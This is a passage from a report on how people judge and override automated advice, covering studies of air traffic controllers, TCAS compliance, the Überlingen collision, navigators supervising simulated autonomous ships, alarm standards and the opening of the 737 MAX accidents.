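Comparing trust with self-confidence explained little of this. On five-point scales, students rated their self-confidence at 3.48 after working alone and their trust in the good aid at 3.35 after training. The ratings were practically the same, although the aid was clearly better than the students. They trusted the poor aid much less (2.53) but still followed it to some extent. Students with more trust relied more on the "Pass" advice (a correlation of 0.31) and performed better (0.32), while self-confidence predicted neither. Feedback made students follow the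 aids more but did not significantly change their reported trust.

Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate, feeling that they should contribute something themselves but also use its help, whatever the quality. An earlier study of human advisers found something similar. Experts accepted about 20 per cent of novices' advice, and even novices accepted no more than 40 per cent of anyone's. If Wiczorek and Meyer are right, telling operators when the decision is theirs will do more good than telling them to trust the system more.

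We can learn less from the experiment about the effect of past false alarms, because its aids produced as many false alarms as misses and half the products really were faulty. Real alarms usually concern rare events, and designers set them to go off early so that they miss as few as possible. Suppose an alarm sounds in 99 per cent of dangerous encounters and 2 per cent of safe ones, and one encounter in 200 is dangerous. Out of 20,000 encounters it gives 99 true alarms and 398 false ones, so four alarms in five are false even though the system classifies 98 per cent of encounters correctly. People learn from this to respond more slowly or less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The engineers on the *Viking Sky* had learned to distrust their oil alarms in much the same way, which was reasonable on most days but dangerous on the day of the accident.

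### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Many encounters have several safe solutions, unlike the cases so far, in which only one option was right. If two solutions are equally good and the operator and the system each pick one at random, they will disagree half the time without either making a mistake.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, studied this kind of disagreement with 16 professional air traffic controllers. They examined strategic conformance, the fit between a machine's way of solving a problem and the person's own. The controllers first solved simulated conflicts between aircraft unaided. Later they faced the same conflicts with an aid that proposed a solution they could accept or reject. According to Leonardo Times, a Delft magazine, half the proposals replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other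 half came from a colleague who had chosen a different but workable one. The controllers believed that all the proposals came from the machine.

In TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance*, participants accepted their own solutions more often than a colleague's, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. They still rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, or 23.8 per cent.

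The controllers probably didn't make most of those rejections for safety reasons, since each had already used the same solution for the same conflict. Style, mood or a better idea that day are more plausible reasons. An operator ashore might likewise reject a fair share of recommendations even from a system that copied their habits perfectly. If so, a company that judges its software by counting overrides would include many harmless differences in taste, unless someone also checks whether the rejected manoeuvres would have been dangerous.

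In a follow-up presented in December 2015, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tried to find out why controllers disagree with themselves. Fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, each solved the same conflict four times, hidden among other scenarios. The two aircraft were crossing at right angles, which leaves no obvious solution. Ten controllers were consistent all four times in at least some respect, such as always turning an aircraft to the right. But only six always moved the same aircraft, and only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. A replay of a controller's earlier solution could therefore easily differ from what that controller would choose today.

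The researchers also tested whether controllers object specifically to advice from machines. They told the controllers that some advice came from a human controller and some from automation. The stated source made little difference to what the controllers did in the simulator, although they viewed the human source more favourably in questionnaires. Only five experienced controllers took part, and some of one controller's data were lost, so the test could have missed a real bias.

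The benefit of matching advice is less certain than the first experiment suggests. In *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016), nine trainees again accepted matching solutions more often, by about as much as in earlier studies, but the effect was not statistically significant. Even if the effect is real, a machine that imitates its operator has a drawback in a safety-critical job, because it would agree most readily in the encounters that the operator habitually gets wrong.

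### Why pilots do not follow alerts

Disagreement with the automation is more dangerous when another aircraft is heading towards the pilot's own. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) describes a simulator experiment in which airline pilots flew towards one of two neighbouring runways while an aircraft approaching the other strayed into their path. A modified version of TCAS commanded a vertical manoeuvre. Pilots failed to reach the commanded vertical speed in 40 per cent of cases, and those cases ended in more near misses.

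When the simulator showed no command, the manoeuvres pilots chose themselves would have satisfied it only 25 per cent of the time. Pilots who did not follow the command were more likely to turn away from the intruder, perhaps because they felt that the turn made the climb unnecessary. Pilots liked richer traffic displays, but these made them follow the command less often and led to more near misses. The extra detail may have made pilots more confident in their own judgement without improving it.

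In a second experiment, 19 people, most without airline experience, pressed a button when they thought the other aircraft was straying towards them, with no alerting system to help. They tended to react when the sideways gap had shrunk to about 1,350 feet, whether the other aircraft was closing slowly or fast. TCAS instead uses the time left. Distance is easier to see on a map, but reacting at a set distance leaves too little time when the gap is closing quickly. In the fast cases, 42 per cent of reactions came too late for any of six avoidance manoeuvres to work.

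This disagreement was about safety, unlike the controllers' disagreement with their own solutions, and the people were usually using the worse rule. Errors can also cluster. A pilot's overall accuracy might look good even though their judgement is weakest in fast encounters, where they are most likely to disagree with TCAS about timing.

Pritchett and Hansman then drew the rule behind the alert on the traffic map to test whether people would agree with an alert they could anticipate. With a simple rule, based on a forbidden zone between the two approaches, the 12 participants reacted closer to the moment of the alert when the map showed that rule. They also did so when the map showed the boundary from a different rule, so the match between map and alert may not fully explain the result. With a better but more complicated rule, participants reacted quickest when the map showed that rule, but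 their reactions varied too much for a firm conclusion.

Pritchett and Hansman (1997) explain in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* why a pilot might want to check an alert before obeying it. The system may fail, and because dangerous encounters are rare, the pilot has seldom seen it succeed. The pilot may have information that the system lacks, such as sight of the other aircraft or a radio message about its intentions. The pilot may also have more confidence in their own reasoning. Pritchett and Hansman cite a survey in which pilots reported deliberately not following TCAS in 24.7 per cent of the cases where it gave a command.

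By the Bayes calculation, only the information argument is a good reason, and only if it favours the pilot's plan strongly enough. Seeing an aircraft helps if it is the right aircraft. The other two reasons may be understandable, but they are not evidence that this command is wrong.

### How often pilots follow TCAS in service

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) uses a year of radar data from ordinary flights in the busiest European airspace, rather than simulator sessions, in which pilots know that researchers are watching. It covers 1,176 initial TCAS commands, or resolution advisories, each lasting at least eight seconds.

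Pilots' responses were graded by two methods. Method A checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. Method B allows the pilot five seconds to react and the aircraft time to accelerate, then checks whether it has changed speed as much as it reasonably could.

| Response after eight seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
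| No response | No separate category | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The fall from 34 to 1 per cent is mainly due to the change in definition. An aircraft climbing fast when the advisory tells it to level off is still climbing eight seconds later, even if the pilot is already slowing the climb. Under Method A, that counts as the opposite direction. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute needs about 11 seconds to reach a climb of 1,500, given the standard reaction and acceleration, so a textbook response would also fail under Method A. The airline association IATA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* recommends Method B to airlines that monitor their own pilots, and Method B's 55 per cent is the fairer figure. It covers 894 advisories, compared with 1,032 for Method A.

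Even under Method B, pilots followed only about a third of commands to climb or descend, the most demanding advisories, compared with roughly two-thirds of commands to level off. When the aircraft was flying level, they properly followed just two of 38 commands to climb or descend and did not respond at all to 24.

Aircraft seem to pass closer together when pilots don't comply with TCAS, though there are few cases. In close encounters where TCAS had commanded a climb or descent, the average vertical gap at the nearest point was about 450 feet when pilots followed the command (five cases), 310 feet when they responded too weakly (23 cases), and 230 feet when they went the opposite way (ten cases). These figures use Method A's grades.

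Radar cannot show why a pilot did not follow an advisory, and Michalski and Drozdowski did not study the reasons. Some pilots will have disagreed with the advisory, while others may have been slow or gentle on the controls. Simulator results in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) suggest that partial compliance is common. Pilots complied fully in 68 per cent of runs, but on average they complied for 96.6 per cent of the advisory's duration.

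Pilots are unlikely to learn from experience how far to trust the system. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), an earlier report on the same radar data, found one advisory for every 6,567 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years.

### Überlingen: two orders and 36 seconds

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft bound for Brussels were on converging tracks at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), found that the company running the control centre had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the required separation.

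The last 50 seconds ran as follows, in universal time.

| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller orders a descent to 35,000 feet | No order from the controller |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands a climb, but the crew is starting to descend | TCAS commands a descent, and the crew disconnects the autopilot two seconds later |
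| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to descend | The crew continues its descent |
| 21:35:10 | The crew continues its descent | TCAS commands a faster descent, and the crew complies |
| 21:35:19 | The crew continues its descent | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands a faster climb | The crew continues its descent |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

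All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev crew had noticed the contradiction. The timeline in BFU's published appendices records one crew member remarking that the command was to climb, and another replying, "He is guiding us down," apparently meaning the controller. The first then asked, "Descend?" FlightGlobal's Learmount suggests the controller's repeated order, seven seconds after the TCAS command, may have confirmed their decision.

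The controller's second order added no new information, although hearing the order again felt like extra evidence. The controller did not know what TCAS had commanded on either aircraft, but the two TCAS units had coordinated their commands, so the Tupolev's command to climb implied that the Boeing was probably descending. The controller's order to descend might have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. Once the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, following that order took the Tupolev towards the Boeing.

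BFU lists the crew's descent against the TCAS command as an immediate cause, but also found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so it would be unfair to blame poor judgement alone. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an article by a company that sells jet flights, the TCAS pilot guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller came first. Japan had asked for clearer rules after a near-collision between two of its airliners in 2001, according to the same article. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, gave resolution advisories precedence over a controller's instructions.

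Pilots must still obey an advisory immediately, even if it contradicts air traffic control, according to *Resolution advisories* (2025) from FOCA, the Swiss aviation office. Under American guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond takes on responsibility for safe separation.

Giving the avoidance system's command precedence spares crews a judgement that they have neither the time nor the information to make. Pilots will sometimes have to follow the worse command, but each crew can rely on what the other will do. Ships' avoidance systems are not linked to each other in this way, so the argument for always obeying a recommended turn is much weaker at sea.

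### What disagreement costs in time

The longer an operator takes to decide who is right, the less time is left for the manoeuvre. A TCAS climb of 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second, so a pilot who starts it four seconds late has gained 100 feet less by the time the aircraft pass. That is a large loss, because the vertical gap in the closest encounters was typically a few hundred feet.

In Pritchett and Hansman's simulator experiment with airline pilots, 20 per cent took longer than the five seconds TCAS allows to react. Only a third of these pilots matched the commanded manoeuvre, compared with 71 per cent of those who had reacted shortly before the alert. Pilots who hesitate may be weighing the command and then rejecting it, though the late pilots could also have run out of time to comply.

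The European radar data suggest that pilots who delay responding to an advisory seldom go on to follow it. Under Method B, Michalski and Drozdowski recorded 63 pilots who had not responded to a climb or descend command within eight seconds. For 41 of them, the command was still active four seconds later. Of these, one had begun to comply weakly, four were moving the opposite way, and 36 had still not responded. If indecision were the main problem, more of them should have complied by then. Many had probably decided against the advisory or never registered it.

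Westin and colleagues' first experiment is more direct evidence that disagreement takes time, because the researchers controlled whether the advice matched the controller's own solution. Controllers responded more slowly when the advice was a colleague's solution instead of their own, although both solved the conflict and the difference in style brought no gain in safety.

Checking also brings back work that the automation was supposed to remove. Pritchett and Hansman point out that the share of commands that pilots reject understates this work, because a pilot who complies may have worked through the whole problem first. The extra workload can then cause problems of its own, as it did for the students in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment.

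On the small ferry, even a short disagreement with the automation could make the takeover too late. In the earlier worked example, the operator had one second to spare after an alarm that gave no recommendation. If the operator took three seconds to read a recommendation and reject it, the takeover would be two seconds late.

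## Navigators deciding whether to override a ship's planned manoeuvre

An airline crew has about five seconds to respond to a TCAS command. A ship's navigator usually has a minute or two, which is long enough to consider whether the planned manoeuvre is good enough to leave alone. The navigator can err by letting a poor plan run or by replacing a good one. Replacing a good plan takes attention away from the other ships and can create a danger that the plan would have avoided.

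### Eight encounters in a Norwegian fjord

*Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) describes a simulator experiment close to the encounter Porathe imagined. The participants were seven senior-year deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea. The researchers told them they were in a remote operation centre, in charge of eight ships whose positions they knew but whose traffic they could not follow in detail. When a ship met a situation that needed checking, it raised a red flag and the navigator went to its simulated bridge.

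The bridge had radar, a wide view of the water and two electronic charts. One chart showed the original route and, as a dotted red line, the planned manoeuvre. The manoeuvre began one to two minutes after the alert, and the autopilot followed the dotted line unless the navigator took control. The researchers chose this interval as a compromise. An earlier alert would give navigators longer to think, but the traffic forecast would be less certain, leading to more false and missed alarms.

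The supervised ship was an 80-metre container ship crossing a ferry route in Storfjorden, where the fjord is three to four nautical miles wide. The eight encounters came from a set of 1,010 real ferry crossings. In several of them, the real vessels had not followed the COLREGs. An experienced navigator had drawn all the planned manoeuvres in advance, but the participants believed they came from an AI.

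In one of the easier encounters, the ship had to give way to a northbound ferry to starboard, and a vessel to port had to give way to the ship. The plan took the ship behind the ferry, as the rules require, so the navigator's best response was to do nothing. Four of the eight plans were good like this one. The other four were worse than the available alternatives, though Madsen and colleagues note that none would have caused a collision. Three experts had judged each encounter independently. Participants were to intervene only if necessary.

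### Scoring an intervention

Each run has one of four outcomes. The navigator can intervene in time when it is needed (a true positive), fail to do so (a false negative), intervene when it is not needed (a false positive), or rightly leave the plan alone (a true negative). Writing TP, FN, FP and TN for the number of runs with each outcome, the researchers used three measures:

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

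specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)

Sensitivity is the share of poor plans that the navigator stops, and specificity is the share of good plans that the navigator leaves alone. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right.

The participants behaved very differently. One intervened in seven of the eight encounters and another in only two. The table compares them with two imaginary navigators who ignore the traffic. Some of the figures are limits worked out from the published results.

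| Navigator | Interventions | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active participant | 7 | 4/4 = 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| Least active participant | 2 | At most 2/4 = 0.50 | At least 3/4 = 0.75 | At most 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Someone who always intervenes | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Someone who never intervenes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The most active participant stopped every poor plan but also replaced three of the four good ones. The least active participant let at least two poor plans run and may still have been more accurate overall. Accuracy alone would not show a company which of them was more likely to miss a dangerous plan.

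Across all 56 runs, the number of needless interventions happened to equal the number of needed ones that participants missed, so the group's sensitivity, specificity and accuracy were identical. All three were at most 0.75, because participants intervened in at least seven of the 28 runs with a good plan. Guessing would have given about 0.50.

### Needless interventions that created danger

Accuracy depended heavily on the encounter. In one, the plan was poor and all seven participants intervened, for an accuracy of 1. In scenario 5, five of the seven intervened although the experts saw no need to, for an accuracy of 2/7, or 0.29.

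Two of those five interventions led to a close-quarters situation, in which ships pass too close to each other to be safe. The navigators did not notice, and when interviewed afterwards they believed they had understood the traffic and acted adequately. An operator who never learns of such an outcome will probably remember the override as a success and become more willing to override next time.

Scenario 5 was difficult partly because a ferry broke the rules by giving way to a larger cruise ship when the ferry was the stand-on vessel. A navigator relying on the COLREGs would have expected it to hold its course. The experts could replay an encounter before judging it, which nobody on the bridge could do.

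Some participants acted very quickly, in one case 15 seconds after the alert. Fifteen seconds may be enough for a simple crossing with one other ship, but it leaves little time to build situation awareness in heavier traffic.

Several of the navigators who intervened needlessly said that they had only wanted to carry out the manoeuvre as soon as possible. They accepted the plan, so in this report's terms they took over without overriding it, but the scoring counts this as a false positive. Turning early can be good practice for a give-way vessel because it shows the other ship what the vessel is doing. If these navigators could have approved the plan and started it at once, they would have had no reason to take the controls.

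### Feeling sure of the system's reasoning

After the eight encounters, the participants rated from 0 to 100 how easily they had understood how the system reached its suggestions. The ratings ranged from 21 to 78, with an average of 59. The researchers found no clear connection between these ratings and either accuracy or how often people intervened. With seven people, only a very strong correlation (above about 0.75) would have been statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Still, the result does not support the idea that operators can tell from their own sense of understanding when to trust a plan.

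The scoring records whether a navigator was right to intervene, but not whether they had the right reason. In one scenario, two ships were approaching from starboard, and the plan was to pass behind the first and then turn to port to leave more room for the second. According to Madsen and colleagues, participants thought the ship was going to turn to port and pass ahead of both, which would have been much more alarming. The actual plan was one of the poor ones, so anyone who took over because of this misunderstanding was still scored as having intervened correctly.

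The participants wanted to see more of the system's reasoning. Showing it may not be enough, since Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, observed a tendency towards passive decision-making when they added such information.

### How far the fjord results reach

The sample is small, and two right decisions out of seven are compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 4 to 71 per cent. The participants were also new to the system, and might have intervened more or less often with more practice.

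The score depends as much on the experts' verdicts as on the navigators' decisions. If the experts had judged that scenario 5 called for an intervention, the same seven decisions would have scored 0.71 instead of 0.29. The researchers' method is to leave out any encounter on which the experts disagree. This makes the scoring fairer, but it removes the cases where a human and a machine are most likely to differ for good reasons.

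The encounters were deliberately difficult, and half of the plans were poor. Most of a voyage is simpler, and the participants did well in the simple encounters. But if a working system rarely makes a poor plan, most interventions may be needless. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of every 1,000 plans are poor and that navigators have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.75. They would stop 15 of the 20 poor plans and replace 245 of the 980 good ones, so only 15 of their 260 interventions, or 6 per cent, would be needed. If one in 16 of the needless interventions led to a close-quarters situation, the navigators would cause about as many of these situations as they could have prevented.

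Because poor plans are rare, most interventions would be unnecessary, just as most alarms are false when the events they warn of are rare. Accuracy is a poor measure of this problem, because a navigator who never intervened would be right 98 per cent of the time. In practice, navigators would probably intervene less often once they had seen that most plans were good. That would raise their specificity, but they might also miss more of the poor plans.

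### Room for judgement in the rules

The COLREGs often allow several right answers to an encounter, because Rule 8 calls for positive action in "ample time" without giving figures, so a programmer has to choose them. In their verdicts, the experts assume that each encounter has one right answer.

Weber, Aylward and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*, studied Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a program made by the marine technology company Wärtsilä for navigators on board. AIM calculates changes of course or speed that would avoid a collision or grounding, and displays a main suggestion and some alternatives. No suggestion takes effect unless the navigator accepts it.

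Two settings largely determine the advice: the smallest acceptable distance between the two ships at their closest point of approach, and how many minutes before that point the advice should appear. A longer warning results in an earlier, smaller turn.

Suppose a ship at 15 knots is heading straight for an anchored vessel and has to pass it at half a nautical mile. The angle of the turn, θ, follows from the distance D at which the ship turns:

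sin θ = 0.5 / D

If the ship turns 22 minutes before it would reach the vessel, D is 5.5 miles and the turn is about 5 degrees. If it waits another 14 minutes, D is 2 miles and the turn is about 14 degrees. Both turns give the same passing distance. The early one leaves more time to correct a mistake, but another ship might not notice 5 degrees, and Rule 8 also requires a change of course large enough for others to see readily. A program set to act early and an officer who prefers a larger, more visible turn can therefore disagree while each follows part of the same rule.

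Common practice does not give a single number either. Weber and colleagues cite an analysis of 13 days of traffic in Norwegian waters, in which ships acted on average about 18 to 20 minutes before the closest point and passed each other at about 0.6 miles. Both figures varied widely. Another analysis found that ships near the Danish island of Anholt kept about a mile clear ahead and astern but only 0.4 miles to either side. In the narrow strait between Helsingborg and Helsingør, they kept about 0.3 miles clear all round. An officer in the strait would find software set for open water far too cautious.

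The researchers set AIM to half a mile and 24 minutes. They chose 24 minutes partly because the runs lasted only 20 to 25 minutes and the advice had to be on the screen from the start. Some of the disagreement they found about timing therefore comes from the experiment's schedule.

Two programs can disagree in the same way. Lighthouse (2023), the Swedish organisation that ran the research programme behind this work, reported that different settings led to different actions in simulations, and warned that autonomous ships may be hard to predict in traffic.

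### Nineteen navigators and an adviser

The researchers tested AIM with 19 Swedish navigators, seven of them fourth-year students, in simulators at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. The navigators took part three at a time, each steering a different ship in the same traffic. They completed three scenarios, some with AIM and some without. Before each run, they had about ten minutes to write down which ship mainly concerned them, what they planned to do and what they expected the other ships to do.

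| What the researchers compared | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The ship the navigator and AIM were mainly avoiding | 44 of 56 | 79% |
| The navigator's plan and AIM's main suggestion, same type of manoeuvre | 40 of 55 | 73% |
| The same, counting only nearly identical manoeuvres | 17 of 55 | 31% |
| What the navigator expected of another ship and AIM's main suggestion for that ship | 56 of 110 | 51% |
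| What the navigator expected of another ship and what it did | 67 of 109 | 61% |
| The navigator's plan and their own manoeuvre, with or without adjustments | 51 of 58 | 88% |

Navigators and AIM usually agreed on the type of manoeuvre, but often not on its timing or size. In 23 of the 40 matching plans, the navigator intended to manoeuvre later than AIM, and therefore by more. These figures may overstate the agreement, because the navigators may have been able to consult AIM while planning. Weber and colleagues write in one place that the instructor switched AIM on after the navigators had written their plans, but elsewhere list AIM among the information the navigators could use.

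An autonomous ship would carry out AIM's main suggestion by itself. Navigators on the other ships predicted that suggestion about half the time, only slightly less often than they predicted each other's actions. Wrong predictions led to no unsafe situations in these runs, because people made small adjustments as the traffic developed. An autonomous ship whose manoeuvres other navigators fail to predict is therefore not necessarily dangerous, provided that somebody still has room to adjust.

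Unlike the ship in the fjord, AIM never acted on its own, so the navigators were free to ignore its advice. It still seems to have influenced them. In 11 of 29 runs with AIM, they probably followed its advice instead of their original plan. Few runs departed completely from the plan, so much of this influence was probably on the timing or size of a manoeuvre.

### Advice the navigators did not share

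In the Halland scenario, a navigator was overtaking one ship while another approached from ahead, 12 miles away, with land to starboard. AIM's main suggestion was to turn to port, which only one navigator had considered. Under Rule 14, two power-driven vessels meeting head-on should both turn to starboard. The approaching ship's copy of AIM was suggesting a starboard turn, so the two turns together could have created a new crossing situation.

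There were nevertheless good arguments for the turn to port. It kept the ship away from land and gave the overtaken vessel room to turn to starboard, and the head-on rule arguably did not apply yet at 12 miles. Most navigators instead seem to have counted on the approaching ship to turn far enough to starboard for them to overtake on the port side. Weber and colleagues point out that this may itself break the COLREGs. The navigators were relying on another officer's good seamanship, which a programmer could hardly write into the software as a rule.

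In the Anholt scenario, which ship had to keep clear depended on whether the ships were crossing or one was overtaking the other. A vessel is overtaking, and must keep clear, if it approaches from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam. At a smaller angle, the ships are crossing. AIM calculated that they were crossing, which made the ship ahead the give-way vessel. Several navigators on the ship behind thought they were overtaking and planned to keep clear. Rule 13 requires anyone in doubt to assume that they are overtaking, so their caution was defensible even though AIM's calculation was correct.

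Some navigators on the ship ahead also thought that the ship behind was overtaking them. When navigators on both ships make this mistake, the ship behind keeps clear and they pass safely. But if a program controls the ship behind and applies the exact angle in the rules, it holds its course as the stand-on vessel. The officer ahead, still expecting to be overtaken, also holds course, so neither ship gives way. A supervisor ashore could then have good reason to override a plan that follows the rules precisely.

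Other disagreements arose because navigators misunderstood the manoeuvres shown on the display. In the Fehmarn scenario, one ship was purely a stand-on vessel, and its navigators were puzzled that AIM suggested any manoeuvre. AIM was suggesting that the ship hold its course and speed for at least 15 minutes and turn only if the other ships had done nothing by then. AIM also offered a full 360-degree turn without marking it as an emergency measure, and some navigators took it for an ordinary option.

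A more basic limitation is that AIM assumes all other ships will keep their course and speed. It accounts for how each ship relates to its own ship, but not for how the other ships will respond to each other. The navigators regarded this wider view as the core of good seamanship, and all agreed that an algorithm could not have it. Their own predictions suggest that they find it difficult too. Weber and colleagues think many of them focused on how each ship related to their own and thought less about encounters between the others.

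*Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports from group interviews that navigators whose plans differed from AIM's advice early in a scenario strongly criticised the advice, soon disregarded the system and sometimes called it dangerous. Those whose plans it matched at first seemed more tolerant of later mismatches. Neither reaction is a good guide to whether the next suggestion is sound; early agreement, for example, may only mean that the first situation was easy.

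Most of the navigators still liked AIM. They valued being able to play a manoeuvre forward to see where it led, and one compared AIM to a co-pilot. Another said that a navigator "must not be afraid to say that AIM is wrong". All 19 were Swedish men, and none had started with a negative attitude to such systems. The simulated weather was perfect, so the study cannot show how they would have treated the advice in fog or a strong current.

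### Trust and authority in 2026

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Antwerp, reached more people but put them under less pressure. It collected 66 completed responses between December 2025 and April 2026, about half of them from captains or officers of the watch. Respondents looked at still images of a clear encounter and then of an ambiguous one with more vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy, and described what they would do. They then saw the same situations again with an AI assistant's decision and a simple explanation.

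The navigators' trust in the assistant was practically the same after both encounters (p = 0.94). They tended to reject statements that it was deceptive or unreliable but were neutral about statements that it deserved confidence. Age and experience at sea made no clear difference. Their median answer to whether they had changed their intended action after seeing the assistant was 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5.

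The respondents had little reason to change anything, because the assistant was always right and they had mostly reached the expected answer themselves. This result therefore does not show that they were stubborn, nor does their steady trust show that they would have noticed a bad recommendation. Jirak and colleagues acknowledge that the still images may not have been realistic enough. Another 100 people opened the survey without completing it, so those who finished may have been more interested in the technology than most seafarers.

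In their comments, respondents worried about faulty sensors and jammed satellite signals, and that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic themselves. Some also thought the assistant could give young officers confidence. The two views are compatible, since an officer can gain confidence from a system's agreement without getting better at recognising its mistakes.

In *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation*, Kondratyev, Khekert and colleagues (2026) tested a decision-support system on a real vessel. They ran 40 trials over five days, from transit through a narrow channel to securing the mooring lines, and deliberately degraded one or more sensors in 16 of them. The system combined satellite positioning, radar, laser ranging, cameras and other sources. It calculated an upper bound on its position error and compared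 this with a limit of 2 metres in the channel and 0.5 metres relative to the berth in final docking. As its measurements became less reliable, it transferred more authority to the operator.

The operators accepted 14 of 16 recommendations (88 per cent) and overrode two. With so few cases, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 to 98 per cent. Even this range is too narrow, because only two research operators made all the decisions, and one person's habits could account for both overrides. Operators who have developed or tested a system may also judge its faults better than a ship's crew would.

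Kondratyev and colleagues used records of operators' actions to study transfers of authority and response times, but their experiment did not cover workload or trust. To judge operators' decisions from such records, a researcher also needs a judgement of whether each recommendation was sound. In an invented example, operators accept 18 of 20 recommendations. If all 20 were sound, the two overrides were needless and specificity was 0.90. If exactly two were poor and the operators overrode those two, sensitivity and specificity were both 1. If two were poor but the operators overrode two others, sensitivity was zero.

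## Designing alarms, recommendations and defaults

Refineries and chemical plants had to deal with floods of alarms long before autonomous ships did. Their alarm-management standards, ISA-18.2 in the United States and IEC 62682 internationally, define an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. If engineers can't write down a response, the signal should not be an alarm, though it can still go into a log or appear silently on a display. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, also gives target rates, and treats about one alarm every ten minutes in steady running as a load that an operator can probably manage. The engineers on the *Viking Sky* had roughly 200 alarms in two morning watches, hours before the blackout. If those were ordinary four-hour watches, that is about four every ten minutes.

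The alarm need not display the response, because the operator may know it from training or find it in a procedure. The response to a low oil level is short enough to print on the alarm. When a ship is on a collision course, however, the response depends on the traffic, so an engineer can write little more in advance than "assess the encounter and choose a manoeuvre". Almost any alarm would satisfy the rule with a response that vague. For ships, a more useful test is whether an operator can complete the response in the available time.

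### What the shipping standards require

IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010) goes a little further towards a remedy. Alert messages should be "completed with aids for decision-making, as far as practicable", and the crew should be able to call up an explanation or justification of an alert. A recommended turn would count as an aid, but so might a list of nearby ships. The phrase "as far as practicable" also allows a manufacturer to leave the aid out where it is difficult to provide.

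The standard has four priorities: emergency alarm, alarm, warning and caution. The first two call for immediate action. A warning concerns a condition that is not yet hazardous but may become so, and a caution is a steady light that needs no acknowledgement. If the crew silences an alarm without acknowledging it, it normally sounds again after 30 seconds. An unacknowledged warning repeats or becomes an alarm within five minutes. These intervals suit a bridge with officers on it, but on the small ferry with 20 seconds to spare, a silenced alarm would normally sound again only after the impact.

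The 2026 code for autonomous ships follows the basic principles of the bridge standard and extends them to alerts from every system that the ship and its remote operation centre depend on. On the ships it covers, these would include engine-room alarms like those on the *Viking Sky*, which no such standard governed. IMO says an alert should let the operator "sufficiently understand the consequences of the situation and determine appropriate actions". The operator still determines the action, so an alarm that recommends no action is acceptable if it comes with enough information.

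Under the code, the control system should be able to "suggest mitigation actions" if the ship no longer meets its stability criteria. The code has no matching provision for collisions, possibly because a stability remedy depends mainly on the ship and the waves, while an avoidance manoeuvre also depends on what other crews do.

Several provisions address problems that came up in the MUNIN trials. An audible alert should direct the operator to the display that shows the cause. A station that handles several ships should group alerts by ship, and an operator should be able to pass one ship's alerts to another station. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review of the approval. Only one location may have control at a time, and both the ship and the centre must show which location has it. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides.

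It is much easier to let an operator override the automation immediately than to ensure that the operator immediately understands the situation. Under the code, the operator should have both instant control and ample time to establish situation awareness, which is possible only if the ship stays safe while the operator does so.

### The 737 MAX: many alerts and no checklist

In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the pilots faced alarms that offered no remedy and automation that counteracted their inputs. A Lion Air aircraft crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On each flight, a faulty sensor gave too high a reading for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The false reading set off a stall warning, which shakes the control column, and made the airspeed and altitude readings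 differ between the two sides of the cockpit. It also activated MCAS, a flight-control function that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. When the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS pushed it down again.

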